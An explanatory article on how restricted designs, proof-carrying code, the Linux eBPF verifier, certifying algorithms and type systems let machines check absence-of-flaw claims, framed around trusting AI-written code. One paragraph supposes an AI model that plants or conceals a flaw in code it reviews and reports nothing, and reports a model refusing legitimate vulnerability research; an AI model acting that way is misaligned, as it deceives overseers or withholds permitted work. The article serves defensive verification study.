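# How restricted designs replace claims that no flaw exists with certificates a machine can check

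## Why is "no flaw exists" hard to check, and what can take its place?

In software security, a restricted design limits how a program is written or what it can do, so that a machine can confirm the absence of one named kind of flaw. A programmer who accepts a stricter language or fewer permissions, for example, can then get a certificate. This is an object, such as a mathematical proof, that establishes a claim about the program if the object passes a simple mechanical check. Engineers have built versions of this into compilers, web browsers and operating systems for decades. It matters most when people have little reason to trust whoever wrote the program they receive, which has become common now that AI models write code at length.

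Suppose a company asks an AI model to write a file-upload service that stores customers' photographs and documents and makes thumbnails. The model returns a few thousand lines of code and a statement that the code contains no vulnerabilities. That statement is an absence claim, a claim that a system has no flaw of a given kind, and here it covers every kind of vulnerability.

An upload service's code could have many kinds of flaws, including all three of these from Anthropic's (2026) public ledger of flaws that its models have found in open-source software. In the image library libvips, the camera metadata inside a picture leads to a write through a corrupted pointer. In the content manager Joomla, a path traversal flaw lets a crafted parameter make the server load a file it should never touch. In the chat server Rocket.Chat, a flaw let a stranger delete files without logging in.

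### One bad input is enough, a failed search is not

If the service has a path traversal flaw, a single input proves it. Someone uploads a file named `../../config` and checks where it landed. If it landed outside the upload directory, the claim that no flaw exists is false, no matter who suggested the file name or why. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which covers a trial of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on more than fifty of Cloudflare's own code repositories, describes how a model can supply such evidence itself. The model writes code that should trigger the suspected bug, compiles it, runs it, and revises its guess if nothing happens.

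Reviewers can therefore check claims that a flaw is present one at a time, and at scale. By 2 November 2026 outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the findings in Anthropic's ledger and confirmed 6,009, about 94%. An earlier agent was less accurate. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues checked 50 of the agent's 984 bug reports by hand and found that 56% were valid. But a false bug report only wastes some of a reviewer's time.

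No similar check can show that a flaw is absent. Programmers usually test code on an example with a known right answer, such as a short list and its sorted version. But as Maaz and colleagues point out, a developer who did not think to test an odd case probably did not think of it when writing the code either. Their agent used a stronger technique, property-based testing, in which the tester states a general rule ("the output is in ascending order") and a tool generates inputs in search of a counterexample. This still covers only a sample of the possible inputs. A twenty-character file name from an alphabet of 64 can take 2^120 values, roughly 10^36, and variation in the file's contents adds many more possible inputs.

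The searcher also has to recognise a failure when it happens. Fuzzing, which feeds a program malformed input until something breaks, catches crashes, but it doesn't help when a service shows one customer another customer's files without crashing. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026) reports that researchers at Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 ran an automated system over 3,915 open-source projects and counted 14,090 vulnerabilities, only 8% of which fell into the categories that fuzzers handle. Unit 42 named none of the affected projects, so outsiders cannot check the count. If it is even roughly right, years of fuzzing would have revealed little about most of these vulnerabilities.

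The developer Nolan Lawson (2026), in *You can just choose how many bugs you want now*, reports that AI agents will find about as many bugs in a complex system as he asks for, and that the only question left is when to call the work done. When a search finds almost nothing, the result alone does not show whether the search was weak or the code was clean. In the spring of 2026, Mythos produced five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and curl's maintainers rejected four of them. *Enklare AI-verktyg hittar samma buggar som Mythos*, a Swedish news report from etn.se, gives two explanations. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, concluded that the excitement about the model had mostly been marketing. But other AI tools had already cleared two or three hundred bugs out of curl over the preceding months, so perhaps there was little left to find.

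Fixing the flaws a search finds doesn't show that no flaw exists. Researchers at Northwestern University had AI agents patch 112 real security bugs, then ran the tests that each project's maintainers had written for the fix. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) reports that the newest Claude model in the study stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the maintainers' tests about 61% of the time. Some patches blocked the one known path to the flaw but left the flaw in place.

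### What a clean review is worth

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) tested a model on 21 logic bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026. A logic bug is a violation of a rule that the software should follow, often one that nobody wrote down. The bugs came from four widely used libraries: the database SQLite, the image decoder image-png, and the compression tools zstd and Brotli. The researchers gave the model the source code from before each fix and asked it for inputs that would expose a bug. These figures come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*.

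The model, Claude Mythos 5, had three runs per bug with each method and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. A bug counted as found if some input made the old and repaired versions behave differently. In half the trials the model had only the code, and in the other half the researchers also told it which rule the code broke.

| Method | Bugs found from the code alone (of 21) | Bugs found with the broken rule supplied (of 21) |
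|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs (the model argues in prose that the code is right) | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution (an engine solves for inputs that reach a given point) | 0 | 13 spotted while reading the code, 2 confirmed by the engine |
| Fuzzing with a model's help | 0 | 1 |

The best method, with three attempts, missed 10 of 21 known bugs. A stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, found 15 by code review, though it may have remembered some of them. It found ten of the twelve bugs that at least one model recognised when the researchers asked about them without showing the code, and five of the nine that no model recognised.

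Those rates allow a rough calculation. Let *p* be the probability, before any review, that the service contains a certain flaw, and *d* the probability that the review finds the flaw if it is there. After a review that finds nothing, the probability that the flaw is there anyway is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

Someone who starts at even odds that the flaw exists and uses Mythos 5's rate, *d* = 11/21, ends with a probability of about 32%, or 22% with Mythos 5.2's rate. This reduction is useful, but it concerns only one flaw and falls far short of establishing "no vulnerabilities". The numbers are also rough, because 21 bugs from four libraries are a small sample and an upload service is a different kind of program.

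A run that missed a benchmark bug could still report others. The runs found 316 bugs outside the original set, all in old versions of the projects, and maintainers already knew of or had fixed 189 of them.

Informal proofs caught 8 of the 21 bugs when the model wasn't told which rule to check, and all 21 when it was. Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped* reports a similar result from a newsletter writer's own unreviewed test, in which coding agents reviewing their own work caught 13 in 100 serious production failures, and all of them when asked the right question. Nobody can tell a company with a new upload service which rule its code breaks, but the company can decide which rules matter most and ask about those by name.

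All of this assumes that the reviewer reports what it finds. The model that wrote the upload service may also review it, and if it planted a flaw or conceals one, it can submit the same empty report as an honest reviewer who found nothing. A search can also be incomplete for reasons unrelated to the code or to any intent to deceive. For example, Cloudflare found that Mythos Preview sometimes pushed back on legitimate requests for vulnerability research. The company could hire a second reviewer, but it would have to trust that reviewer's report in the same way.

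### What Rice's theorem rules out

No tool can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is safe. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that this limit applies to any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack.

No tool can decide, for every program, whether it ever writes outside the upload folder. If such a tool existed, we could use it to tell whether any program P halts on any input *x*. We would build a new program that simulates P on *x*, discards anything P tries to write, and writes a file outside the folder if the simulation finishes. This new program breaks the rule exactly when P halts on *x*, so checking it with the tool would tell us whether P halts. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can do this for every program and input.

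The asymmetry between presence and absence survives at this level too. A patient tester can work through all inputs, a few steps of each at a time, and if some input causes a bad write the tester will reach it eventually. If no input does, the tester goes on for ever. (A real server has finite memory, so in principle one could list its states. A single kilobyte has 2^8192 of them.)

The theorem rules out only a single method that answers correctly for all programs. It can still be possible to show that a particular program is free of a flaw, and there are two ways around the theorem.

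One option is to consider fewer programs. If every program in some class is a fixed list of steps, with no loops and every file name spelled out, a tool can read the list and check whether any step writes outside the folder. The other option is to prove the property for the program at hand. Logicians have had tools for this since the 1960s, notably Hoare logic, which derives what must be true after each statement of a program from what was true before it. *Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic*, by Le, Raad and colleagues, uses a counterpart to Hoare logic that proves bugs are present. Hoare-style proofs have taken experts years, but that may be changing. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

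### A certificate on six vertices

A small example from graph theory shows what a certificate does. A graph is a set of points (vertices), some of which are joined by lines (edges). A cycle is a route along the edges that returns to its start without repeating any other vertex. The example graph has six vertices, A to F, and seven edges: A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E, E–F, F–A and A–D. An untrusted helper says that this graph has no odd cycle, meaning a cycle with an odd number of edges.

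This is a claim that something is absent, and the obvious way to check it is to list the cycles and count. There are only three here, but a graph with ten vertices on each side, and an edge from each vertex to every vertex on the other side, has 100 edges and more than a trillion cycles.

So the company instead asks the helper to colour every vertex red or blue, with no edge joining two vertices of the same colour. The helper answers that A, C and E are red and B, D and F are blue. The company can check this colouring by looking at each edge once.

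| Edge | Colours | Different? |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | red, blue | yes |
| B–C | blue, red | yes |
| C–D | red, blue | yes |
| D–E | blue, red | yes |
| E–F | red, blue | yes |
| F–A | blue, red | yes |
| A–D | red, blue | yes |

The colouring establishes the claim because a walk around any cycle switches colour at every edge and ends on the colour it started with. The number of switches must be even, so the cycle has an even number of edges. This rules out every odd cycle without anyone having to list the cycles.

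The colouring is the certificate, and the procedure that goes through the edges is the checker, the program that accepts or rejects a certificate. If the colouring passes, the graph has no odd cycle, even if the helper chose the colours at random or meant to deceive. This guarantee is the checker's soundness, which means that whatever it accepts has the property. If the helper had painted D red by mistake, the checker would have rejected the colouring, although the graph has no odd cycle. If the graph had also contained the edge A–C, which creates a triangle with B, no colouring would have passed.

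Two parts of the arrangement still need care. The first is the specification, the precise statement of the property. If the company wanted a graph with no cycles at all, "no odd cycle" is the wrong specification, and the checker will accept the graph above. This mistake is easy to make in software. Maaz and colleagues built a testing agent that reported a bug in a Python date library because the library's Easter function returned days other than Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, a consequence of using the Julian calendar.

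The other is the trusted computing base, which is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. Here it includes the specification, the checker, its compiler and runtime, the hardware, and the list of edges, since a colouring of a different graph proves nothing about this one. Even a short checker can be wrong. If it compared the colours on each edge but didn't confirm that only two colours occur, it would accept a triangle painted red, blue and green. Real checkers have bugs too. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's researchers found more than 100 in the Linux kernel's checker that vets small programs before they run.

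The company in the example hardly needed the helper, because a computer can find a two-colouring or an odd cycle about as fast as it can check one. An untrusted but capable helper is more useful with programs, where finding a proof can take enormous effort but checking it stays mechanical. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* similarly argues that graders should judge AI-written code by a machine-checkable witness that it meets an explicit specification, because adding more tests cannot prove that it does.

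### Rejecting good programs on purpose

Every graph without an odd cycle has a two-colouring, so a helper can always produce the certificate. But for programs in a general-purpose language, a sound checker must reject some that satisfy a property such as never writing outside their folder. Suppose instead that every program with this property had a certificate the checker accepts. A machine could then try all possible certificates in turn while also searching for an input that makes the program write outside its folder. One of the two searches would always succeed, which would decide the property for every program, and Rice's theorem rules that out.

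Fleischmann, Kaindlstorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Constraint Based Test Oracles for Program Analyzers*, consider it bad for a verification tool to fail to verify a safe program, and worse for it to verify an unsafe one. But designers of everyday bug-finding tools often give up soundness on purpose, because programmers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. A clean run of such a tool therefore shows only that its search found no bugs.

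A restricted design constrains programmers from the start, steering them towards programs that a checker can handle. The company might require the upload service to store files only through `save(contents)`, which picks a random name inside the upload folder, and allow no other way to write to disk in the code. The customer's file name becomes a label in a database and never reaches the file system. A simple checker can confirm that the code calls no other operation that writes to disk, provided the language doesn't let code disguise such a call. If that holds and `save` is correct, no upload can write a file outside the folder, however muddled the rest of the code is.

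The rule also excludes good programs. A careful programmer could accept customers' file names, clean them properly and keep their folder structure. The checker rejects that version even though it might be safe and some customers would prefer it.

Requiring a certificate shifts the work from the company to the helper. Under review, the company must search for flaws, and every flaw it misses counts in the helper's favour. The helper must instead produce something that passes when a certificate is required. A lazy or incompetent helper fails to do so, and a hostile helper that insists on breaking the rule cannot succeed while the checker and the rest of the trusted computing base are sound. In each case the company ends up with a poorer upload service or none, but it loses no safety with respect to the specified property. That guarantee is limited to the specified property, so a hostile helper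 can still choose the worst program that the checker accepts.

The company can put the restriction in the language, the code's surroundings or its permissions. A memory-safe language lets a program use only the memory it is entitled to, which would rule out the libvips bug. A sandbox encloses the thumbnail code and limits what it can read, write or call, whatever the code does inside. To restrict permissions, the company can give the code a capability for only the upload folder. A capability is an unforgeable token that both names a resource and grants its use.

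The company can instead leave the code alone and restrict the claim. It can replace "no vulnerabilities" with "no upload ever overwrites an existing file", which someone can state precisely and perhaps prove. The narrower claim leaves a lot out. For example, a service that satisfies it, written in a memory-safe language and running in a tight sandbox, can still show one customer's photographs to another, because the service needs access to both customers' files to do its job. To rule that out, someone has to specify who may see what. Some requirements of this sort involve comparing several runs of a program, which makes them harder to check than a rule about where files go.

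## How can a program or an answer carry its own proof?

A rule such as "this code reads and writes only its own memory" is precise enough for the code's author to prove and a machine to check. In 1996 George Necula and Peter Lee, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, used this idea to develop proof-carrying code, a way of delivering software. The producer sends a program with a proof that it is safe, and the recipient runs the program only if the proof passes a check.

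*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) applied this to an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's memory and devices. Applications can run faster if they place small pieces of code inside the kernel, but one stray write there can corrupt the whole machine. Necula and Lee wanted a kernel to accept such code from anyone, as raw machine instructions, and run it without checking its safety during execution.

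### From a safety policy to a checked proof

The host (here the kernel) starts by publishing a safety policy, which serves as the specification. The policy has three parts:

- a precondition, which lists what the code may take for granted when it starts, such as which addresses it may read
- a set of proof rules, which fixes the steps of reasoning that a proof may use
- a formula generator, which turns any program into a logical formula whose truth guarantees that the program is safe.

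The generator needs no information about the program's purpose. It works backwards from the last instruction. For each read, it adds the requirement that the address is readable at that point, and for each write, that the address is writable. At a branch, it covers both paths. The finished formula has the form "for all starting values of the registers and memory, if the precondition holds, then so do all the requirements".

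In one of Necula and Lee's examples, the kernel keeps a table in which each entry has a tag and a data word. A program may read both words of its own entry, but it may change the data word only if the tag is not zero. Their seven-instruction program adds one to the data word if the tag is not zero. The generator's formula for this program requires both words to be readable, and the data word to be writable whenever the tag is not zero. Both requirements follow from the precondition in a few steps.

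The producer proves the formula by any means and attaches the proof to the program. The host runs the generator itself on the code it received and checks that the attached proof establishes exactly the formula the generator produces. Necula and Lee's checker was about five pages of C and took 1.4 milliseconds on the table example.

To show that this arrangement is sound, they described an idealised processor that checks every address and gets stuck if an instruction tries to access a forbidden one. They then proved that a program whose formula has a proof never gets stuck. A real processor lacks these checks, but it runs such a program the same way because the checks would never fail.

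### A loop that sums an array

The generator cannot trace a loop backwards through an unknown number of iterations, so loops need something extra. The code below adds up an array `a` of `n` numbers.

```
i := 0
s := 0
while i ≠ n:
    s := s + a[i]
    i := i + 1
return s
```

Suppose the host's precondition is that n ≥ 0 and that the code may read a[j] whenever 0 ≤ j < n. Necula and Lee's packet filters, small programs that sort network traffic, have a very similar precondition. The danger is that the code might read a[n] or beyond.

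To rule that out for every length, the producer supplies the invariant 0 ≤ i ≤ n, a condition that holds every time execution reaches the top of the loop. The generator uses it to cut the loop into pieces without cycles, which leaves three conditions to prove.

| Condition | Formula | Why it is true |
|---|---|---|
| The invariant holds on entry | if n ≥ 0, then 0 ≤ 0 ≤ n | i starts at 0 |
| The read is safe | if 0 ≤ i ≤ n and i ≠ n, then 0 ≤ i < n | a number that is at most n and differs from n is below n |
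| Each round preserves the invariant | if 0 ≤ i ≤ n and i ≠ n, then 0 ≤ i + 1 ≤ n | a whole number below n is at most n − 1 |

Together these cover arrays of every length, because the invariant holds at the start, each round preserves it, and every read is safe while it holds. The proof also has to account for machine arithmetic, in which adding one to the largest number that fits in a register gives zero. That can't happen to i here, because i is below n and n fits in a register.

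The host doesn't have to trust the invariant. If the producer had supplied 0 ≤ i ≤ 10, the third condition would be false for longer arrays. With only 0 ≤ i, the second would be false, because nothing would keep i below n.

None of this shows that the code returns the right sum. The policy would have to require that, and the producer would have to add "s equals a[0] + … + a[i − 1]" to the invariant. Nishimura (2025), in *Towards Practical Program Verification for the Linux Kernel*, describes having to write an invariant for every loop as a potential major obstacle.

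### Why tampering doesn't help an attacker

Suppose an attacker intercepts the program and changes the first line to `i := 1`. The loop now skips the first number, and if the array is empty, i starts above n and the loop runs past the end of the array. When the host runs the generator on the altered code, the entry condition becomes "if n ≥ 0, then 0 ≤ 1 ≤ n", which is false for n = 0. The old proof doesn't prove this new condition, and no other proof can exist if the policy's rules are sound.

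If the attacker instead changes `s + a[i]` to `s - a[i]`, the three conditions stay the same and the proof still passes. The altered program returns the wrong number, but it reads only what the policy permits. An attacker could also rewrite both the code and the proof until the check succeeds, but the resulting program would still satisfy the policy.

Unlike a proof, a digital signature shows only who sent a program. In *Proof-Carrying Code*, the 1997 paper that sets out the theory, Necula points out that even trusted people make mistakes or act maliciously.

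### How well it worked on packet filters

Necula and Lee tested the method on four packet filters. A packet filter is a small routine that checks each packet arriving from the network and decides whether to pass it to an application. Their policy let a filter read the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, write only to the scratch area, and jump only forwards, which guarantees that it finishes.

| What the filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof (bytes) | Checking time (milliseconds) |
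|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. A theorem prover that Necula and Lee called a toy found them in 5 to 10 seconds, though at first the programmer sometimes had to supply a fact about arithmetic.

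The filters ran about ten times as fast as equivalent ones in the standard Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), which interpreted each filter and checked it as it ran. They were about 25% faster than filters protected by software fault isolation, which inserts checks into machine code, and about twice as fast as filters written in the safe part of the programming language Modula-3.

The check happens once, when the filter is loaded, and the filter then has to save enough time on each packet to make up for it. For the TCP filter, the proof-carrying version's total time, including the check, fell below BPF's after 1,200 packets, Modula-3's after 10,500 and fault isolation's after 28,000. The test network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so 28,000 packets took about half a minute.

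These good results come from four short, hand-written programs without loops. The tenfold gap is also partly because interpreting code is slow, and Linux now compiles such programs before running them. Necula and Lee also tried one program with a loop, a 39-instruction checksum routine. It ran twice as fast as the operating system's own C version, and its proof took 3.6 milliseconds to check, but they had to write the loop invariant by hand. They also warned that proofs could in principle grow exponentially with program size.

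In his 1997 paper *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula doubted that proving finished machine code safe would scale to realistic programs. He proposed that compilers produce the proof while translating from a safe language, since the compiler already has the information needed to show that the source program is safe. In a later textbook chapter of the same title, he reported that a system named Touchstone had verified even very large programs.

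### What if the policy is wrong?

A proof shows that a program is safe only if the rules it uses are sound. Necula admitted in 1997 that he had chosen the rules for arithmetic "a bit haphazardly", adding more as needed. Touchstone's policy for Java has about 150 proof rules, and the host must trust them all. If one of them wrongly implied that some address is safe to write, a hostile producer could use it to build a valid proof for an unsafe program.

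In 2001, Andrew Appel replied with foundational proof-carrying code, in which the host starts from a definition of what each machine instruction does, written in a general-purpose logic. The producer must define any further rule, such as "a non-empty list is a pointer to two readable words", in terms of the machine and prove it as a theorem. A false rule has no proof, so the host no longer has to trust a long list of rules. This takes much more work for the producer, and Necula defends Touchstone's larger trusted base on those grounds.

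The definition of the machine can still be wrong or incomplete. Vanegue (2014), in *The Weird Machines in Proof-Carrying Code*, argues that an attacker can exploit any behaviour of the real machine that the model omits. Necula and Lee's idealised processor, for example, deliberately leaves out caches, timing and interrupts. A program could satisfy their memory policy and still leak a secret through its running time.

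Vanegue also objects that two different programs can satisfy the same proof, so the proof doesn't show that the recipient has the program the author intended. The altered sum above is an example. But Necula and Lee set out to accept any program that obeys the policy, whoever wrote it. Someone who also needs to know that the code is unaltered can add a signature, as Vanegue recommends.

### The Linux kernel searches for the proof itself

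People can extend the Linux kernel, for instance to monitor network traffic, by writing programs in a restricted bytecode called eBPF (extended Berkeley Packet Filter). eBPF grew out of BPF, the system that Necula and Lee measured their filters against. When someone loads an eBPF program, a part of the kernel called the verifier analyses it without any proof from the producer, and Linux runs the program only if the verifier accepts it.

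*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes how the verifier goes through a program's possible paths, tracking the range of possible values for each register and which of its bits are known. The verifier uses this information to check that every memory access stays in bounds and that the program terminates. The kernel therefore doesn't have to trust the programmer or the compiler, but it must trust the verifier. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) reports that nobody had comprehensively established the verifier's soundness.

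The verifier rejects many safe programs, partly because it tracks each register separately. Cai and colleagues give the example of a program that stores two records in an 800-byte buffer. The first record takes up *u* bytes, where *u* is between 0 and 800. The second starts at byte *u* and may fill the remaining 800 − *u* bytes, so it never runs past byte 800. But the verifier records only that the second record's starting point and length are each between 0 and 800. It adds the two ranges, calculates that the write might reach byte 1,600, and rejects the program.

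Loops can also make the verifier reject a safe program. The verifier works through a simple loop one iteration at a time, and *BPF loop verification with scalar evolution*, a news item from LWN, reports that this can make it hit its instruction limit when a better method would not. The reason for a rejection can be hard to find. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026) reproduced 235 rejections and concluded in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* that the error message shows where the verifier stopped, which may not be where the program lost the fact needed for the proof.

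### Sending the kernel a proof after all

One remedy is a cleverer verifier, but that would put more complicated code inside the kernel. Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, a message to Linux's developers, proposes to let the producer help. In Sun's system, the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF), the verifier works as before until it reaches an access that it cannot show to be safe. It then pauses and writes down a formula:

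P ∧ ¬C

P describes the path through the program up to the access, and C is the condition that makes the access safe. The formula is true for exactly the inputs that reach the access and break the condition. If no inputs make it true, the access is safe.

The kernel sends this formula to an ordinary program outside the kernel, which runs a solver called cvc5. The solver searches for a proof that the formula can never be true. The kernel checks that proof and, if it passes, resumes the analysis with the new fact.

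For the 800-byte buffer, the proof has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. Twenty of them handle conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. The central step is the one the verifier missed, *u* + (800 − *u*) = 800, which shows that the write ends at byte 800. The proof then assumes, as the formula does, that the write ends beyond byte 800, which is a contradiction.

Sun reports that BCF accepted 403 of 512 programs that the verifier had rejected, about 79%. The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the largest took just under three seconds to check. The kernel doesn't have to trust any of the solver's more than 500,000 lines of code. The checker has about 5,000 lines, far more than Necula and Lee's five pages, and Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it.

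The 79% figure comes from a collection of rejected programs, so it can't be generalized to all eBPF programs. Starovoitov (2025), who maintains the eBPF code, replied to the proposal by asking which gaps in the verifier the system fills beyond three that the paper discusses. He also asked why the evaluation used 512 programs when Sun's online collection held about 1,500 program files. Sun answered that many of the files came from the same source programs, and that removing those that put the verifier through the same analysis left 512.

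Other designs move more of the work to the producer. In Proof-Carrying BPF, which Cai and colleagues also describe, the compiler runs a copy of the verifier in advance and puts the proofs the verifier will need into the program file. In *VEP*, by Wu, Feng and colleagues, programmers annotate their source code, and a compiler carries the annotations into the bytecode for a small checker to use.

*Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) presents the prototype closest to the 1996 scheme. A tool outside the kernel finds the loop invariants and the proof. The kernel's checker confirms that each invariant holds on entry, that each round preserves it, and that it justifies every memory access, as in the array example. So far the prototype handles only some eBPF programs, and its results are preliminary.

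### Proving one answer at a time

In all these systems the proof covers every run of a program, but it can be much easier to prove that a single answer is right. In a 2011 survey, Ross McConnell, Kurt Mehlhorn and colleagues described certifying algorithms, which return a certificate with each answer.

Suppose a program reports that 21 is the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462. Part of this is an absence claim, that no larger number divides both. A certifying program also returns the numbers −3 and 7. The checker confirms that 21 divides both 1,071 and 462, and that

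−3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = 21.

Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 also divides the left-hand side, and therefore divides 21. So no common divisor is larger than 21.

As with the two-coloured graph, the checker rejects a wrong answer even if the program that produced it is buggy or hostile. Checking the answer involves only the one input the user already has, whereas showing that the program has no bug would involve all possible inputs. Rice's theorem does not rule out this check, because the checker examines numbers and not the behaviour of a program.

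In exchange, the user must check every answer and has no guarantee that the program will produce an acceptable answer next time, or any answer at all. If the program steers a vehicle, rejecting an answer at the wrong moment could itself be dangerous.

Checking that an answer is correct also doesn't reveal what else the program did. Suppose a company uses an untrusted program to sort a list of a customer's file names. The company can easily check that the list is in order and contains the same names as before. But the program could have deleted the files while sorting their names, so the company would still have to run it where it can't access the files.

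### Proving that no solution exists

Some of the largest certificates for single answers come from SAT solvers. These programs take a formula with true-or-false variables and look for values that make it true. Engineers use them to check chip designs, for instance by asking whether any input makes two circuits behave differently.

If a solver finds values that satisfy a formula, anyone can check them by substituting them into it. If it reports that none exist, that result covers every possible combination of values. With 300 variables there are 2^300 combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The solver can support this result with a record of its reasoning.

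Take a formula that requires all four of these statements to hold:

1. A or B
2. A or not B
3. not A or B
4. not A or not B

Statements 1 and 2 together require A to be true, whether B is true or false. Statements 3 and 4 likewise require A to be false. These conclusions contradict each other, so no values satisfy the formula. Each step uses a rule called resolution, which combines two statements that disagree about one variable and drops that variable. The checker only has to confirm that each step follows the rule and that the last step produces a contradiction. BCF's proofs work in the same general way, with additional rules for arithmetic.

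Checking a proof is mechanical, but it can take a lot of computation. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver to show that every way of colouring the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 red and blue gives the same colour to some three numbers with a² + b² = c². The proof took up about 200 terabytes.

### Certificates for an AI model's answers

In the preprint *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) propose treating the answers of AI systems this way, in a scheme they call proof-carrying output. A named authority, such as a tax office, publishes a precise rule φ that takes an input *x* and an answer *y* and yields 1 if the answer complies. The AI system returns *y* with a proof that φ(x, y) = 1, and an independent checker confirms the proof before anyone acts on the answer.

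The scheme also keeps a record for auditors. Before acting, the user enters a cryptographic commitment in a ledger that only allows additions. The commitment covers the question, the rule, the answer, the proof, the checker's version and the time. The user reveals the proof only in an audit, and the commitment prevents anyone from replacing it before then. Avni and colleagues built three working examples: a tax calculation, a check that an autonomous vehicle complied with its rules, and a check on how a system arrived at a recommendation.

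If φ is quick to compute, as it may be for a simple tax return, the user could skip the proof and apply the rule directly. The proof is more useful when checking it takes less work than applying the rule, or when an auditor will later want to see how the answer follows from the rule.

Avni and colleagues exclude free-form prose from their scheme, and they do not try to verify that the inputs are authentic or that the published rule is correct. A taxpayer who enters a false income can therefore get a valid proof of the wrong tax. If someone asks an AI model whether to contest a tax bill, there is no φ for the answer to satisfy.

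## Which flaws do memory-safe languages and type systems rule out?

Necula's proposal to let the compiler produce the safety proof builds on work programmers already do. In a typed language, each piece of data has a type, such as number, text or file, and the compiler rejects code that uses data in a way its type doesn't allow. This check, which programmers run many times a day, amounts to a small proof about the program.

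### How a type check becomes a guarantee

Suppose the upload service contains the expression `size(photo) + 1`, where `photo` is a file and the function `size` takes a file and returns a number. The compiler can give the whole expression a type in five steps.

| Step | Conclusion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `photo` is a file | declared in the program |
| 2 | `size` turns a file into a number | declared in the program |
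| 3 | `size(photo)` is a number | the function gets the type it expects |
| 4 | `1` is a number | rule for numerals |
| 5 | `size(photo) + 1` is a number | the sum of two numbers is a number |

This chain of steps, called a type derivation, serves as a certificate. The checker only has to confirm that each step follows one of the language's typing rules. The expression `photo + 1` has no derivation, because no rule gives a type to the sum of a file and a number. Compilers can usually build the derivation from the declarations, so the programmer doesn't have to supply one.

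A derivation is only worth something if the typing rules are sound. In 1978 the computer scientist Robin Milner proved this for a small language and summed up the result in a slogan: well-typed programs cannot "go wrong". The usual form of the proof today, which Andrew Wright and Matthias Felleisen introduced in 1994, has two parts:

- progress: a well-typed program has either finished or can take another step, so it is never stuck at an operation that makes no sense, such as adding 1 to a file
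- preservation: when a well-typed program takes a step, what remains of it is still well typed.

Being well typed is therefore an invariant, like 0 ≤ i ≤ n in the loop that summed an array. If the photo has 4,000 bytes, the expression above becomes `4000 + 1`, which is still well typed, and then `4001`, which is finished. The language's designers prove the theorem once, and it covers every program that passes the check.

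Like any sound check of this kind, the check must reject some harmless programs, such as `if 1 = 1 then 5 else photo + 1`, which always returns 5. The guarantee also covers only what fits the theorem's definition of going wrong. In most languages, a division by zero halts the program with an error message, which is a legitimate way to finish under that definition.

Memory-safe languages such as Java and Python use the same allowance. They check every array index while the program runs and raise an error if the index is out of range. A garbage collector, which is part of the runtime, frees memory once the program can no longer reach it. The collector itself uses time and memory, which is one reason people kept writing operating systems and browsers in C and C++, where the programmer frees memory by hand.

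### What Rust rejects, and why

Rust, a language that first reached a stable release in 2015, does without a garbage collector. Its compiler works out in advance when each piece of memory can go, and rejects programs that might use the memory afterwards. It relies on three rules:

- every value has exactly one owner, and the program frees the value when its owner goes away
- other code may borrow the value through references, either any number that only read it or a single one that can change it
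- no reference may outlive the value it points to.

The following four lines break the third rule.

```
let photo = vec![7, 8, 9];
let first = &photo[0];
drop(photo);
println!("{first}");
```

The first line creates a list of numbers, which `photo` owns. The second borrows the first number. The third passes the list to `drop`, which frees it, and the fourth prints the borrowed number, which is a use-after-free. A C compiler accepts the equivalent program, and by the time the last line runs, the memory may hold another customer's data or bytes that an attacker chose.

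Rust's borrow checker, the part of the compiler that enforces these rules, determines that the borrow begins on line 2 and must last until line 4, where the program last uses `first`. The program gives the list away on line 3, during the borrow, so the compiler reports "cannot move out of `photo` because it is borrowed". Swapping the last two lines fixes the program.

If line 3 were `photo.push(10)`, which adds a number to the end of the list, the danger would be harder to see. A list that outgrows its space moves to a larger block of memory and frees the old one, which would leave `first` pointing to freed memory. The second rule forbids this even if the programmer declares the list changeable, because `push` needs the only reference to the list and `first` is still in use.

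The Rust compiler can't determine every array index in advance, because some depend on user input. For these it inserts a run-time test, and if the index is out of range, the program panics, meaning it stops in a controlled way. The producer of proof-carrying code had to supply a loop invariant to avoid such tests. Rust programmers mostly accept the tests and the occasional panic instead.

### "Unsafe" as an escape hatch

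Rust's borrow checker rejects the obvious way to create two references that can each change a different half of a list. The halves don't overlap, but the checker doesn't track which elements an index covers. Rust's standard library provides `split_at_mut`, which creates both references inside a block marked `unsafe`.

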